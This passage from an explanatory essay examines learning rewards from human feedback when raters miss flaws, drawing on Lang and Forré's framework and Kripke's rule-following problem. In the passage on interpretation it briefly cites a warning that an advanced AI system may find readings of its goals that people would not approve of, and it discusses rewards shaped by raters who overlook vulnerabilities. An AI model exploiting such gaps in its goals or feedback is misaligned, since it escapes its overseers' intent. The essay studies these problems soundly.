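| D | Validity 1 | 3 |
| E | Vulnerability 1, validity 1 | −2 |

Blocks A to D determine the rewards for syntax errors, simplicity and validity. They do not determine the reward for vulnerabilities, because the rater never believes one is present, so a reward of +1 would fit as well as −5. A learner that ignored the rater's beliefs would match the score of 3 to what block D actually contains and conclude that vulnerabilities do no harm.

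Block E resolves the ambiguity. The rater notices its vulnerability and gives it −2. Since validity is worth 3, a vulnerability must be worth −5. The learner can then give block D its correct score of −2, although the rater gave it 3. D and E have the same actual features but different scores, so a learner that ignored the rater's beliefs and minimized squared error would set the reward for a vulnerability at −2.5.

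Lang and Forré write the remaining ambiguity as Λ(ker E ∩ V). V contains the rewards the learner considers possible, and ker E contains the reward changes that would leave all the rater's feedback the same. Λ converts whatever is in both sets into changes in the true value of outputs. The ambiguity disappears if the actual features of every possible output are a weighted combination of the features raters believed were present in the outputs they judged.

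Prior knowledge can fill a gap in the feedback. In another example, a child rates stories, none of which is scary, so the learner can't tell from the ratings how much the child likes scary ones. But if the learner already knows that the child's reward for scariness is exactly the opposite of their reward for moral lessons, it can work out the first by learning the second.

So raters can misjudge some outputs, as long as they recognize each kind of flaw at least sometimes. If they recognize that some short proofs are invalid, the learner can infer the reward for invalidity and apply it to the proof with ten million steps.

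However, the theory assumes that the learner knows every output's actual features, so applying it requires knowing whether the long proof is valid. Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a very capable AI model. Developers would still have to extract the right features from them, which is much the same problem as finding the direct translator.

The learner must also know what raters believed. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments. The description of raters' beliefs can be inexact, as long as it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the true description allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. The theory also assumes that raters give scores. If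 they only make comparisons, the guarantee needs a further condition that real models' representations typically don't meet.

Feedback alone can't show whether the description of raters' beliefs is right. A rater who gives block D a score of 3 may have missed the vulnerability, or may have seen it and not cared. Both explanations fit the score, but they imply different rewards. The method therefore replaces a choice between reward hypotheses with a choice between hypotheses about beliefs. This often helps because developers can ask raters what they noticed or test them on code with planted vulnerabilities.

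### Approval under better conditions

On another account, the correct score is the one raters would give after ideal reflection or with enough help. This account could cover both the education plans and the proof, and developers can partly put it into practice. Lang and Forré cite work from 2022 in which critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. They also cite studies from 2024 in which training AI debaters to be more persuasive made human judges better at identifying the truth.

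In a similar reply to Kripke, philosophers have argued that what a person means by "plus" depends on how they are disposed to answer, including how they would answer if they could handle much larger numbers. Paul Boghossian objects that some numbers are so large that adding them would take a brain the size of the universe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, giving the right sum with such a brain would show no more about a person's actual dispositions than beating Magnus Carlsen with it would show about their actual chess ability. Similarly, a rater given the ability to grasp a ten-million-step proof might judge it correctly, but it isn't clear that this judgement would extend the actual rater's standards.

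Smaller improvements, such as making sure raters are rested and sober, avoid Boghossian's objection but face another. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that meaning depends on the answers people give in normal conditions, when nothing interferes with their thinking. But someone who meant quus could also answer 125 in those conditions, by mistake. Warren would apparently have to exclude this possibility by adding that the person means plus, which is what the account was supposed to explain. An account of ideal rating has the same problem if it defines ideal conditions as those in which raters choose correctly.

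Helping raters can also change their answers. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* predicts that different ways of asking about values will interact differently with people's biases, and suggests that asking for a preference in light of a particular argument may work better than asking directly. Someone then has to choose the argument. Suppose raters prefer the century of study if they hear the case for it first, and early job training if they hear the case for that first. "What raters would approve with help" then describes two opposite rankings, and the raters' past approvals don't favour either order of arguments.

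### A decision still to be made

If neither independent facts nor improved judgement can rank the education plans, the correct ranking may depend on a decision people have not yet made. The philosopher George Wilson gave a similar reply to Kripke, in which the meaning of an expression takes shape only over time.

The best argument for making such decisions openly is that the reward model will rank the plans anyway. Suppose it scores the century of study 0.4 points higher because of some accident of pretraining. If the reference policy is equally likely to recommend either plan and β is 0.1, the optimized policy will recommend the century of study about 55 times as often as the alternative. Nobody chose this preference, and the score looks just like one based on evidence. If designers make the choice and publish it, other people can at least see that it was a choice and object to it. Designers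 could also decide that the policy should present both plans without recommending one.

Critics of Wilson's view object that it may amount to subjectivism. If a designer's decision makes a ranking correct, it is hard to see how the designer could ever decide wrongly. Critics also say that the view faces Kripke's problem again, because the decision has to apply to cases the designer never considered.

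That second objection matters in practice because designers have to express their decisions in a finite number of words and examples. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) draws on Wittgenstein's idea that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. It warns that an advanced AI system may find valid interpretations of its goals that people wouldn't approve of. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that ambiguity can arise when a rule is vague or inconsistent, but also when a well-written rule has different interpretations in different contexts. More careful drafting can reduce these problems but can't anticipate every case.

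In Kripke's answer, as Barman and colleagues describe it, an extension of a rule is correct because it survives a community's ongoing practice of correction, not because of any inner fact about the speaker. They note that human speakers continue to be corrected, whereas a model is tested only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. Designers could bring reward models closer to the human situation by publishing contested cases and collecting new comparisons when people object to a decision.

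This approach suits the education plans, where the correct score may depend only on people's considered views, but not the proof, because a whole community can accept an invalid proof and never notice the error. Designers therefore aren't free to choose a score just because nobody can check it.
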